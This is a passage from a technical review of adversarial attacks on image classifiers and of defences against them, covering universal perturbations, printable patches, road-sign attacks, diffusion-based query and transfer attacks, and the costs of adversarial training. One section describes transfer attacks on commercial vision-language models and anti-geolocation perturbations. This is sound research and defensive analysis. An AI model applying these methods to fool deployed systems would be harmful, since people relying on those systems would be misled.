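where $x$ is a random image, $\tau$ is a random viewing condition, $F_1$ to $F_K$ are the substitute models and $t$ is the target class. Removing one of the averages gives an attack without that property. A pattern may therefore fool a model on thousands of image files and fail once someone prints it, and a painted toy may work from every angle without affecting any other object.

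Optimizing an attack for its average effect makes it weaker in the best case. Suppose one change raises the target class's score by 6 when the camera faces the object but lowers it by 2 at each of nine other angles, for an average effect of −1.2. A change that raises the score by 2 at every angle has a better average, although it is only a third as strong from the front.

### One change for many images

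Each photograph lies at its own distance from a classifier's boundaries, so it would be natural to expect each to need its own perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single, very small changes that mislead a network on most natural photographs. Such a change $v$ has to satisfy

$$\|v\|_p\le\varepsilon,\qquad P_x\big(F(x+v)\neq F(x)\big)\ge 1-\kappa ,$$

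where $\kappa$ is the share of images on which it may fail. $F(x)$ is the model's own label for the unaltered image, which may be wrong. The resulting "fooling rate" therefore counts changed labels, and a few of the changes may be corrections.

The search works through a set of photographs:

1. Start with $v=0$ and add it to the first photograph.
2. If the label changes, go on to the next photograph.
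3. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that takes this photograph across a boundary, and add that to $v$.
4. Shrink $v$ if it exceeds the limit, and continue until it fools enough of the photographs.

Universal perturbations reach fooling rates of up to 93%, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022). One made for VGG-16 also changed about 56% or more of the labels on each of five other networks, so it had some effect as a black-box attack. The attacker doesn't need much data. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports fooling rates of 50% or more from around 2,000 photographs, and describes a later method that uses none.

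Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described their changes as "quasi-imperceptible". *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out that a 4% distortion is often just visible to people. A 4% distortion of every pixel value would be about 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, slightly above the common limit of 8.

### Patches and solid objects

The adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues, which served as the pixel-level baseline in the tests of feature-level attacks, limits the area of the change instead of its strength. A patch that covers a sixteenth of a 224 × 224 photograph contains 9,408 values, and the attacker may set each one freely. The attacker optimizes the patch's average effect over photographs, positions, sizes and angles, as the later feature-level attacks do. The resulting patch is universal, targeted and printable. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) notes that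 the attacker needn't know the scene in advance and could share the patch online for others to print. In a well-known example, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a classifier labels a photograph of a banana as a toaster when a patch lies beside the banana.

*DPatch* (2018), which applies the idea to object detectors, explains the effect by salience. A classifier has to give one label to a scene with several things in it, and training makes the patch stand out more than the rest. Salience to a network differs from salience to a person, though. Casper and colleagues found that small natural pictures of the target class hardly affect the label, even when people notice them easily.

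*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) extended the averaging to solid objects with a method named Expectation Over Transformation. For a texture $x$ and its altered version $x'$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\log P(t\mid\tau(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[d(\tau(x'),\tau(x))\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

For a solid object, $\tau$ includes a program that renders the textured object from a random viewpoint. The attacker backpropagates through that program and averages the gradient over many viewpoints. The distance $d$ compares the original and altered objects as the camera would record them, so a change to the underside counts only when it is in view. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labels a rifle.

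The averaging prepares an attack only for the conditions the attacker simulated. Universality can also be a drawback. *TPatch* (2024) notes that an ordinary patch by a road affects every passing vehicle and so may attract attention. It investigates a patch that affects one chosen vehicle when the attacker triggers it.

### Tests on commercial road-sign systems

Most physical tests use research models. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes both a universal patch designed for automatic checkouts and attacks with high success rates against standard road-sign classifiers. But a production car also has components other than a classifier, and these can change an attack's outcome.

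Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks against commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025). Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but they didn't generalise, and overall success was much lower than expected. A likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it.

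Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 90% of video frames, the camera records 20 frames as the car approaches, and the system remembers the sign after one detection. If the frames were independent, the attack would hide the sign throughout only $0.9^{20}\approx12\%$ of approaches. Memory would help an attack that makes a false sign appear. If that attack worked in only 10% of frames, the car would register the false sign on 88% of approaches. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so real figures would be less extreme, but success on single photographs doesn't directly predict success on the road. This fits the finding of Evtimov and colleagues that the code around a model matters as much as the model.

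### Disguise and survival

A printed square of coloured static looks odd on a wall or a shirt. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, searched an image generator for patches that hide a person from a detector and still look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog. People judged them more natural than earlier patches, while the attack remained competitive. A dog on a T-shirt gives a passer-by little reason for suspicion, so describable content has a real advantage here. (A rating of how natural a picture looks is still only indirect evidence about what passers-by would notice.)

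It is less clear that generators help attacks survive printing and photography. Both processes blur fine detail and shift colours, which large shapes survive better than single-pixel noise. A generator tends to draw large shapes, but a pixel-level search can produce them too if it penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and averages over blur and lighting. In Casper and colleagues' printed test, the pixel-level patches did at least as well as the generator's, so smoothness and averaging may be enough for an attack to survive.

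### Fewer variables to search

Image generators could also help an attacker who can only submit images and read the model's probabilities. The simplest way to estimate a gradient without parameters is to change one variable at a time:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i}\approx\frac{S(z+h\,e_i)-S(z)}{h}.$$

Here $S$ is the score the attacker wants to raise, $h$ is a small amount and $e_i$ means that only variable $i$ changes. Each gradient takes one query per variable, plus one for the starting image. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 variables, so ten gradient steps would take about 1.5 million queries. A generator with 130 input variables would need about 1,300.

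The example exaggerates the generator's advantage, because an attacker doesn't have to test pixels one at a time. One common method, known as NES, changes all the variables at once in a random direction $u_k$, then makes the opposite change:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x-\eta u_k)\big]\,u_k .$$

With 60 queries, this method tests 30 directions. The estimate is noisy but can be good enough to improve the attack. A pixel-level search can also reduce the number of variables without a generator by changing whole blocks of pixels together. A space of 130 variables may contain no image that fools the model.

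In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) directly tested how to use queries by adapting six query methods to the latent values of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The attack runs the generator backwards from a photograph to a partly noisy version, then removes the noise in five steps. It adjusts the latent values before the first step and after each one, with a limit of 60 or 120 queries each time, or 360 or 720 in total. The table gives average accuracy for four of the methods on eleven classifiers, which labelled 89.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

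| Method | What it changes at a time | Accuracy, 360 queries | Accuracy, 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | All latent values, in a random direction | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | Blocks of values, from large to small | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Square | One square window | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | One value | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Using a latent space didn't make the one-value-at-a-time method effective. How much an attacker learns from each query seems to matter more than the number of variables.

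The strongest attack without queries, a transfer attack, reduced accuracy to 17.7%. Four of the six query methods reduced it further with 720 queries. However, the main comparison includes no pixel-level query attack, so the improvement may come from the queries rather than the generator.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that uses only the model's final label. ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack was 37.9% after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. The extra queries moved the images closer to the originals, leaving them right at the classifier's decision boundary. Many were then classified correctly again once saved as ordinary image files, because saving rounds each pixel value to a whole number. An attack that barely succeeds may fail after this rounding, and is even more likely to fail after printing.

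### Searching through written edits

In Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, the attacker searches over sentences. Their method, Adversarial Scenario Attack, combines an image editor that follows written instructions with Gemma, a language model that also accepts pictures. It may show the classifier at most 100 pictures for each original:

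1. Gemma looks at the photograph, its correct label and the results so far. It proposes one edit to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the object's material or colour.
2. The editor carries out each proposal, and the classifier returns its confidence scores. An edit's attack score is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. A positive result means an error.
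3. Gemma learns which edit did best. Its next proposals develop that edit and avoid whatever the weaker ones had in common.
4. The program joins the best edit to the others with "and", one at a time, and keeps a combination only if the attack score rises.
5. When the classifier errs, Gemma compares the edited picture with the original. It checks that the main object is the same and that the edit looks plausible. If Gemma rejects the picture, the search continues with its objection on record.

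Song and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs on eight classifiers. Success rates ranged from 77.9% to 97.7%. The table compares five of the results with the best of four earlier query attacks.

| Classifier | Success | Average queries when successful | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.9% |
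| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

The query averages leave out failed searches. If every failed search on MambaVision used all 100 queries, the average for that model over all photographs would be about 33. The comparison also favours written edits, because most earlier attacks of this kind must keep their pixel changes within a norm limit, whereas an editor may replace the whole background. The table shows that large, plausible-looking edits find errors quickly, but it can't show that searching through language is better than searching through pixels under the same limit.

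The study's greatest weakness is that Gemma both writes the edits and judges whether they preserved the object, with no reported human check of the labels. As judge, Gemma may miss the same errors it makes as editor, such as a "new material" that turns one kind of object into another. Repeated attempts add to the problem. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of spoiled pictures and a search produces five of them, the chance that it accepts at least one is 41%. Song and colleagues do guard against one error. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of the written edits named another ImageNet class, and they counted any answer naming that class as a failed attack.

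### Reusing the same sentence

A written edit can be universal in a way that a fixed pattern can't, because the editor adapts it to each photograph. For each of 430 classes, Song and colleagues took the sentences that had worked on one photograph and applied them unchanged to 50 new photographs of the same class, 21,500 in all. The error rate averaged over eleven classifiers was 41.8% to 43.8%, depending on the classifier used to find the sentences. Sentences from a simpler search without feedback or combinations gave 26.7% to 31.3%.

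Some of these errors would have happened without the edits. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.85% of ImageNet's validation photographs without any attack. With sentences found on Swin, the corresponding error rate was 49.5%. The edits therefore seem to cause about half of the errors, but this estimate is rough because the two studies used different selections of photographs. The error rate on the same photographs after a harmless edit would have been a better baseline.

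The scoring also exaggerates the advantage over the simpler search. If a search found no sentence for a class, all 50 photographs of that class counted as failures. Suppose the simpler search found sentences for 70% of classes, and each sentence misled the classifier on 45% of that class's photographs. It would score 31.5%, while a search that found equally effective sentences for every class would score 45%.

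The sentences probably transfer because they describe scenes that are difficult for classifiers generally, such as those with unusual backgrounds. With sentences found on Swin, Swin itself misclassified 36.7% of new photographs, while the adversarially trained Inception-v3 misclassified 58.0%. If the search had found weaknesses peculiar to Swin, Swin should have been among the worst affected. The scenes may also be difficult for people, but nobody tested this.

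The finished pictures were more specific to the classifier they were made to fool. Pictures made by querying Swin fooled it 89.3% of the time and ten other classifiers 52.6% of the time on average. ACA and DiffAttack, two attacks that use Swin's gradients through a diffusion model, fooled the same ten classifiers 60.3% and 55.3% of the time on average.

### Transfer through diffusion models

Attackers who can't submit test images depend on transfer alone. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, compared eight earlier transfer attacks with their own, which adjusts the latent values of Stable Diffusion. The main technical obstacle is memory, because computing a gradient through many noise-removal steps normally requires storing every step. Pan and colleagues made each step exactly reversible so the computer can recalculate earlier steps when needed, which reduced peak memory from 37.9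 to 13.1 gigabytes.

The table shows error rates when ResNet-50 was the substitute. VGG-19 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers.

| Attack | Works on | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3% | 19.5% | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| DI-FGSM | Pixels | 75.8% | 65.5% | 18.4% | 17.7% |
| PI-FGSM | Pixels | 75.9% | 76.0% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
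| DiffAttack | Latent values | 75.6% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 56.2% |
| IDATA | Latent values | 78.8% | 71.3% | 53.7% | 59.3% |

The pixel-level attacks transferred between similar networks about as well as the other attacks, but the diffusion-based attacks transferred much better to transformers. A generator trained on natural photographs may steer the search away from features specific to one network design and towards patterns that most networks use.

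These latent changes aren't semantic by the earlier definition, because they are meant to be too slight to notice or describe. Pan and colleagues kept the LPIPS distance below 0.14 in nearly all their tests, and the altered pictures look close to the originals. But the attack is designed to lower LPIPS, so a low score is weaker evidence that the changes are invisible. Whether or not the changes are visible, a generator can improve transfer without adding any feature that a person could name.

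Pan and colleagues instead attribute part of their success to changing only the broad, smooth part of the latent values, on the grounds that different networks process large structures similarly. Their own test of the components doesn't support this, since adding the restriction lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%. It also made the changes less visible, reducing LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138. The restriction might improve transfer if both versions had to look equally close to the original, but they don't report that comparison.

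Luo and colleagues instead confined their changes to fine detail, which people are less likely to see. They too report good transfer across networks and datasets, and successful tests on three online services. The two studies differ too much to compare coarse and fine changes fairly, but neither kind seems necessary for transfer.

### Small changes that carry content

Luo and colleagues' attack is a mixed case. It alters pixels slightly, but its goal concerns the network's internal description of the whole image. For each photograph in a small batch, the search makes the altered image less similar to its original and more similar to the photograph that resembles it least:

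$$\min_{x_i'}\;\Big[s(x_i',x_i)-\min_{j\neq i}s(x_i',x_j)\Big]_+ .$$

Here $s$ measures how similar a network's internal values are for two images, and the brackets turn negative results into zero. The formula contains no class label, so the attacker doesn't need the victim model's list of labels. The change has a semantic goal, but a person would see at most a faint texture around edges.

Universal perturbations can also have content of this kind. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports that even untargeted ones generally push most images towards a single common class. A pattern that makes a network give a dog, a castle and a teapot the same label acts as a feature of that class. The paper also finds that targeted universal perturbations behave more like visible objects than ordinary perturbations do, since their effect is concentrated in particular regions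 and survives when the pattern moves. Although they can look more like content to people, they contain less information that a new network can use to classify real photographs, as measured by the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

Researchers have also tested transfer attacks on vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined small pixel changes that had failed to transfer to commercial models, and found that they were typically uniform, without clear detail. Their method, M-Attack, alters a picture so that random crops of it produce internal values in several open models similar to those produced by a target picture. They reported success rates above 90% on three OpenAI models, which they attributed to the pixel changes carrying details of the target.

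Random cropping also makes the search average over different views of the picture, much as Expectation Over Transformation averages over camera positions. A change that works in many crops relies less on one exact arrangement of pixels, so it could transfer better regardless of what it depicts.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial changes to protect personal photographs, so that vision-language models can't work out where they were taken. The method changes the latent values of a diffusion model and guides the search with GeoCLIP, a network that links photographs to map coordinates. The table shows how often three commercial models placed a photograph within 1 km or 25 km of its true location, so lower figures mean better protection.

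| Model | Distance | Unaltered | M-Attack (pixels) | Latent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 km | 19.1% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| | 25 km | 59.3% | 32.6% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 km | 19.4% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| | 25 km | 56.8% | 39.7% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 km | 18.2% | 13.8% | 3.0% |
| | 25 km | 61.1% | 40.9% | 46.4% |

The latent change was clearly better at hiding a street or neighbourhood, but at 25 km the pixel-level method did about as well on GPT-5 and better on Gemini. Wang and colleagues attribute their results to working on meaning instead of pixels, but they also used GeoCLIP, a substitute model that specialises in locations, and that alone could account for the gain. A pixel-level attack guided by GeoCLIP would help to settle this. Three experts rated the altered photographs above 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the originals, so these changes,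 too, are hard to describe.

### Content or optimisation

Most of these studies change both the content of an attack and the method of finding it, so it is hard to tell which explains the results. One experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. Their search can steer the diffusion model towards the class that the victim model currently ranks second, for instance by making a wolf look slightly more like a husky. This adds content from a wrong class, chosen with only one query per step.

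| What the attack used | ResNet-50's accuracy | ViT-B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the second class only | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| Query search over latent values only | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| Both | 14.2% | 17.3% |

The added content did little by itself but improved a search that was already succeeding. Stronger steering helped more, though it also made the images less like natural photographs by an automated measure and could introduce visible parts of the second class.

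This experiment concerns queries, so it doesn't directly explain transfer. The best evidence on transfer comes from Nakkiran's pixel-level attacks, which rarely transferred when he designed the search to spare other networks. The attacker's objective can therefore determine whether an attack transfers, even when people can't see any content in it. An attack still transfers only if the networks share the pattern it exploits, and content that people recognise is one kind of shared pattern.

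Researchers could separate the two explanations by making four versions of each attack, changing either pixels or latent values, with or without a target picture's content. All four would use the same substitute models, random crops and number of steps, and people would adjust their strength until the changes were equally visible. If content explains transfer, the versions with a target picture's content should transfer better for both pixel and latent changes. If the generator explains it, both latent versions should transfer better, with or without that content.

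## Robustness across kinds of attack and its costs

Defending a classifier requires choosing which attacks to train it against, and the choice can have three drawbacks. Adversarial training may make the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. Training against small pixel changes may leave it vulnerable to changes in colour or shape, and can even make it worse at recognising objects in fog. A network whose prediction stays the same under every small change may also give that prediction when the picture has changed to show something else.

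### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents an artificial problem that no classifier can solve both very accurately and robustly. Each example belongs to a class $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals $y$ in, say, 95% of examples and $-y$ in the rest. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean slightly on the correct side of zero. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the mean is $0.02y$.

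A single weak feature has the correct sign only about 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at $0.02y$ but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The average therefore lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.02}{0.01}\right)=\Phi(2)\approx 97.7\%,$$

where $\Phi(k)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $k$ standard deviations. That beats the strong feature's 95%.

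An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.04 can move the average of the weak features from $0.02y$ to $-0.02y$, so that its sign is right only $\Phi(-2)\approx2.3\%$ of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.96 at worst, so a classifier that uses only its sign is still 95% accurate. A classifier that combines all the features in the best way for ordinary examples would be about 99.2% accurate without an attack and about 10% accurate under one.

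Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, its robust accuracy in this problem is at most $19\delta$. An ordinary accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. The limit exists because the attack makes common examples of one class look like rare examples of the other. An attacked example of class $+1$ usually has a strong feature of $+1$ and weak features that point to $-1$. Unattacked examples of class $-1$ look the same in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels those rare examples correctly must mislabel the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common.

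More training data can't remove this conflict, because even a classifier that knew the exact probabilities would face it. On real images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially for handwritten digits. As the training set grew, adversarially trained networks became less accurate on ordinary images than networks trained without adversarial examples.

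### Whether the loss is inevitable

The artificial problem depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and make no mistakes, with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge implicitly assuming that no classifier could be both robust and very accurate. People seem to be a counterexample for photographs. The team replies that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle patterns that people ignore, and that networks may rely on such patterns even where a robust alternative exists.

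Another objection is geometric. If images of different classes always lay more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, changes of size $\varepsilon$ could never turn two of them into the same image. A classifier that was perfect on both ordinary and attacked images would then exist, although training might not find it. CIFAR-10 can't fully meet this condition at the usual $\varepsilon$, since some attacked images look like another class to people, who would probably classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly. This limits robust accuracy but doesn't explain why ordinary accuracy should fall.

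*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that attackers needed smaller changes to fool the more accurate ones. Its fitted formula for the L-infinity norm predicts that raising accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the change needed. One reason it gives is that a network that can tell similar dog breeds apart must be sensitive to small differences. But a trend among existing networks can't show that every better training method would follow it.

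Public leaderboards provide more recent evidence. The table combines figures from the RobustBench website in April 2026 with those that *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, listed in May 2026. Where a row names no norm, the limit is on the L-infinity norm.

| Test | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
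| | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Highest robust accuracy | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | MixedNUTS, which combines two networks | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 0.5 | Highest robust accuracy | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| | Highest robust accuracy | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

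Since the work of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack have risen together on CIFAR-10, so the trade-off isn't fixed at any particular level. Some robust models are now more accurate on ordinary images than the undefended network on the same leaderboard, but the comparison is uneven because the robust models are larger and many also learned from millions of synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. The two ResNet-50s on ImageNet allow a fairer comparison, and there adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

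The most robust CIFAR-10 network is 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended one on ordinary images but 73.7 points more accurate on attacked ones. It therefore makes fewer mistakes overall once attacks make up about 1.5% of inputs, assuming attackers stay within the limit of 8/255.

### Colour, shape and other attacks

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested how far robustness to one attack carries over to others. They trained each ResNet-50 against one kind of attack, then tested it against all of them. The attacks were the two norm-bounded ones, a spatial attack that slightly distorts shapes, a recolouring attack, and one that alters an image's compressed JPEG form. They limited the strength of each attack so that people would notice the different changes about equally often.

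The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. The last column counts only images that the network labelled correctly under all five attacks. The bottom row shows the source paper's own method.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
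| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Spatial | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Training on norm-bounded attacks helped considerably against recolouring. Against spatial changes, L2 training helped somewhat and L-infinity training hardly at all. By contrast, training on spatial changes or recolouring gave almost no protection against norm-bounded attacks. This asymmetry makes sense because a norm-bounded attacker can change each pixel separately and so can imitate a subtle recolouring, but few pixel changes resemble a recolouring. The network trained on recoloured images was slightly more accurate on unaltered photographs than the undefended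 network.

The benefit doesn't extend to large colour changes. Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts, which can turn a horse green, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network to 8.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a texture attack, so their results don't show whether norm-bounded training helps against one.

Pixel-level adversarial training doesn't seem to protect networks against images made with generators. Newly generated digits fooled the robust digit network of Mądry and colleagues in most attempts. Song, Go and Jung's written edits fooled an adversarially trained Inception-v3 more often than they fooled any of the seven other classifiers tested. Inception-v3 is an old design, so this doesn't show that adversarial training made it more vulnerable. Some evidence suggests that training on generated patches helps against those same patches, but nobody made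 new attacks against the retrained network.

### Fog and contrast

Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling image changes that aren't attacks. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three networks trained against L-infinity attacks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, reports a similar problem on ImageNet, where an adversarially trained network did worse on pictures with altered contrast than AlexNet, a much older design.

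A possible explanation is that adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fine detail, which small pixel changes can easily disturb. The network would then depend more on broad areas of light and dark, which fog and low contrast weaken. Noise mainly disturbs fine detail, so an adversarially trained network should cope with it better.

Averages over many kinds of corruption hide this. On CIFAR-10 images with a standard set of corruptions, an ordinary network listed by Croce and colleagues averages 73.46% accuracy, compared with 82.82% for a much larger network trained against L-infinity attacks. Methods designed for corruptions reach up to 92.78%. The effect of adversarial training on a camera's reliability therefore depends on the local weather.

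### Training against a perceptual distance

Perceptual adversarial training, the method in the bottom row of the table, is an attempt to cover many subtle changes at once. Laidlaw and colleagues keep the formula for adversarial training but replace the norm with LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x,x)\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\Big].$$

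Here $\tilde x$ is the altered image and $d$ is its LPIPS distance from the original. The limit is harder to enforce than a norm, because there is no simple rule for pulling an image back within it. Their strongest attack therefore lets the image stray, at a price. It looks for the $\tilde x$ that maximises

$$L(\theta,\tilde x,y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds a damaging change within the limit. For training, they use a faster version that skips the search for the best $\lambda$ and sometimes exceeds the limit. The network that computes $d$ can be a fixed AlexNet or the classifier itself. In the second case, the distance changes as the classifier learns.

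The resulting network was correct under all five attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative, even though it had not been trained on any of the five. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 16.5 points lower than that of an ordinarily trained network. It was also less robust to L-infinity attacks than the network trained specifically against them.

An alternative is to train on several attacks directly. On CIFAR-10, training on whichever attack did the most damage gave 21.4% accuracy against all four attacks in that test. The best perceptually trained network reached 27.8% in about a quarter of the training time. Training on every attack also reduced L-infinity robustness from 49.0% to 25.7%, so a single network seems to have difficulty resisting every attack well.

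LPIPS is an imperfect limit because an attacker can exploit the network that computes it. To check how serious this was, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for one second each, separated by a blank screen, and asked whether the images were the same. They tested seven attacks, two of which use the gradient of LPIPS, at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance of an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Because these are averages, individual images could still have a low LPIPS distance and an obvious change.

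The perceptual attack still reduced the best ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy and the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8%, so robustness to five known attacks doesn't imply robustness to subtle changes in general.

### Testing against unforeseen attacks

A defender can't predict every attack, so a useful test includes some that were not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues mention two earlier efforts of this kind. In 2018, Brown and colleagues announced a challenge that allowed any image on which people and the classifier disagree. In 2019, Kang and colleagues proposed a measure called Unforeseen Attack Robustness.

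Raw accuracy is hard to compare across such attacks because some are stronger than others. One remedy is to divide a network's accuracy by that of a network trained against the attack in question. Applied to the ImageNet-100 results, this gives:

| Training | Spatial attack | Recolouring attack |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% | 54% |
| L2 | 35% | 45% |
| Perceptual | 79% | 65% |

A specialist network isn't necessarily the most robust to the attack it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, one perceptually trained network had 64.5% accuracy under spatial changes, compared with 53.9% for the network trained on them, a ratio of about 120%.

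Small choices in scoring can matter as much as the choice of attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues report each network's average accuracy on the attacks it hadn't seen. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 attacks, the three unseen results are 39.5%, 7.8% and 53.5%, which average 33.6%, but the published figure is 25.3%. That is about their sum divided by four, as though the network had scored zero on the attack it was trained for. Dividing by three instead reduces the lead of the best perceptually trained network from about 23 points to 15.

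The changes in the test were also not entirely "unforeseen", because perceptual training had prepared the network for a larger set that included most of them. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their perceptual attack could fool the network on nearly every image that the L2 or spatial attack could. Training on a larger set of changes is a sensible way to defend a classifier, but it gives no reason to expect robustness to a visible patch, a green horse or a replaced background.

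### What a certificate for a describable change guarantees

A mathematical proof avoids the problem of missed attacks, at least within a stated family of changes. For a program $T(x,a)$ that transforms an image according to settings $a$, a certificate guarantees that

$$F\big(T(x,a)\big)=y\quad\text{for every }a\in A .$$

If $T$ rotates the image and $A$ contains every angle from −30 to 30 degrees, no rotation in that range will change the label. Testing many angles isn't enough to prove this, since the network might fail between two of them. A proof also requires a bound on how fast the image and the network's scores can change with the angle.

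Suppose that turning a photograph by one degree moves it at most 4 units in L2 norm, and that the gap between the two highest scores shrinks by at most 1 per unit. Checking the network every half degree over a 60-degree range puts every other angle in that range within a quarter of a degree of a checked one, so the picture differs by at most 1 unit and the gap shrinks by at most 1. If the correct class leads by more than 1 at all 121 checked angles, it also leads at every angle in between.

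Checking a grid of values quickly becomes impractical with more settings. Two settings with 121 values each require 14,641 checks, and the eight settings of the simulated street scenes described earlier would require more than $10^{16}$. Some certification methods are more efficient than a grid, but changes described by only a few numbers are still generally easier to certify. Other methods average the network's answers over random settings and give a guarantee that holds with a stated high probability.

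A certificate for rotation covers that photograph, that program and that range of angles. It does not cover a rotated picture that is also foggy unless $T$ includes fog. A tilted camera may also record something slightly different from what the program computes. If $T$ is an image generator, the certificate covers only pictures that the generator can produce from the permitted latent values.

The guarantee also concerns only the network's label, and a proof can't show whether people would still give the picture that label. A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, but a network with a certificate for every angle would still have to label it a 6.

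### Too much stability

The same fault can occur with pixel changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images changed so that people label them differently but the network doesn't. Ordinary adversarial examples change the network's label but not the one people give.

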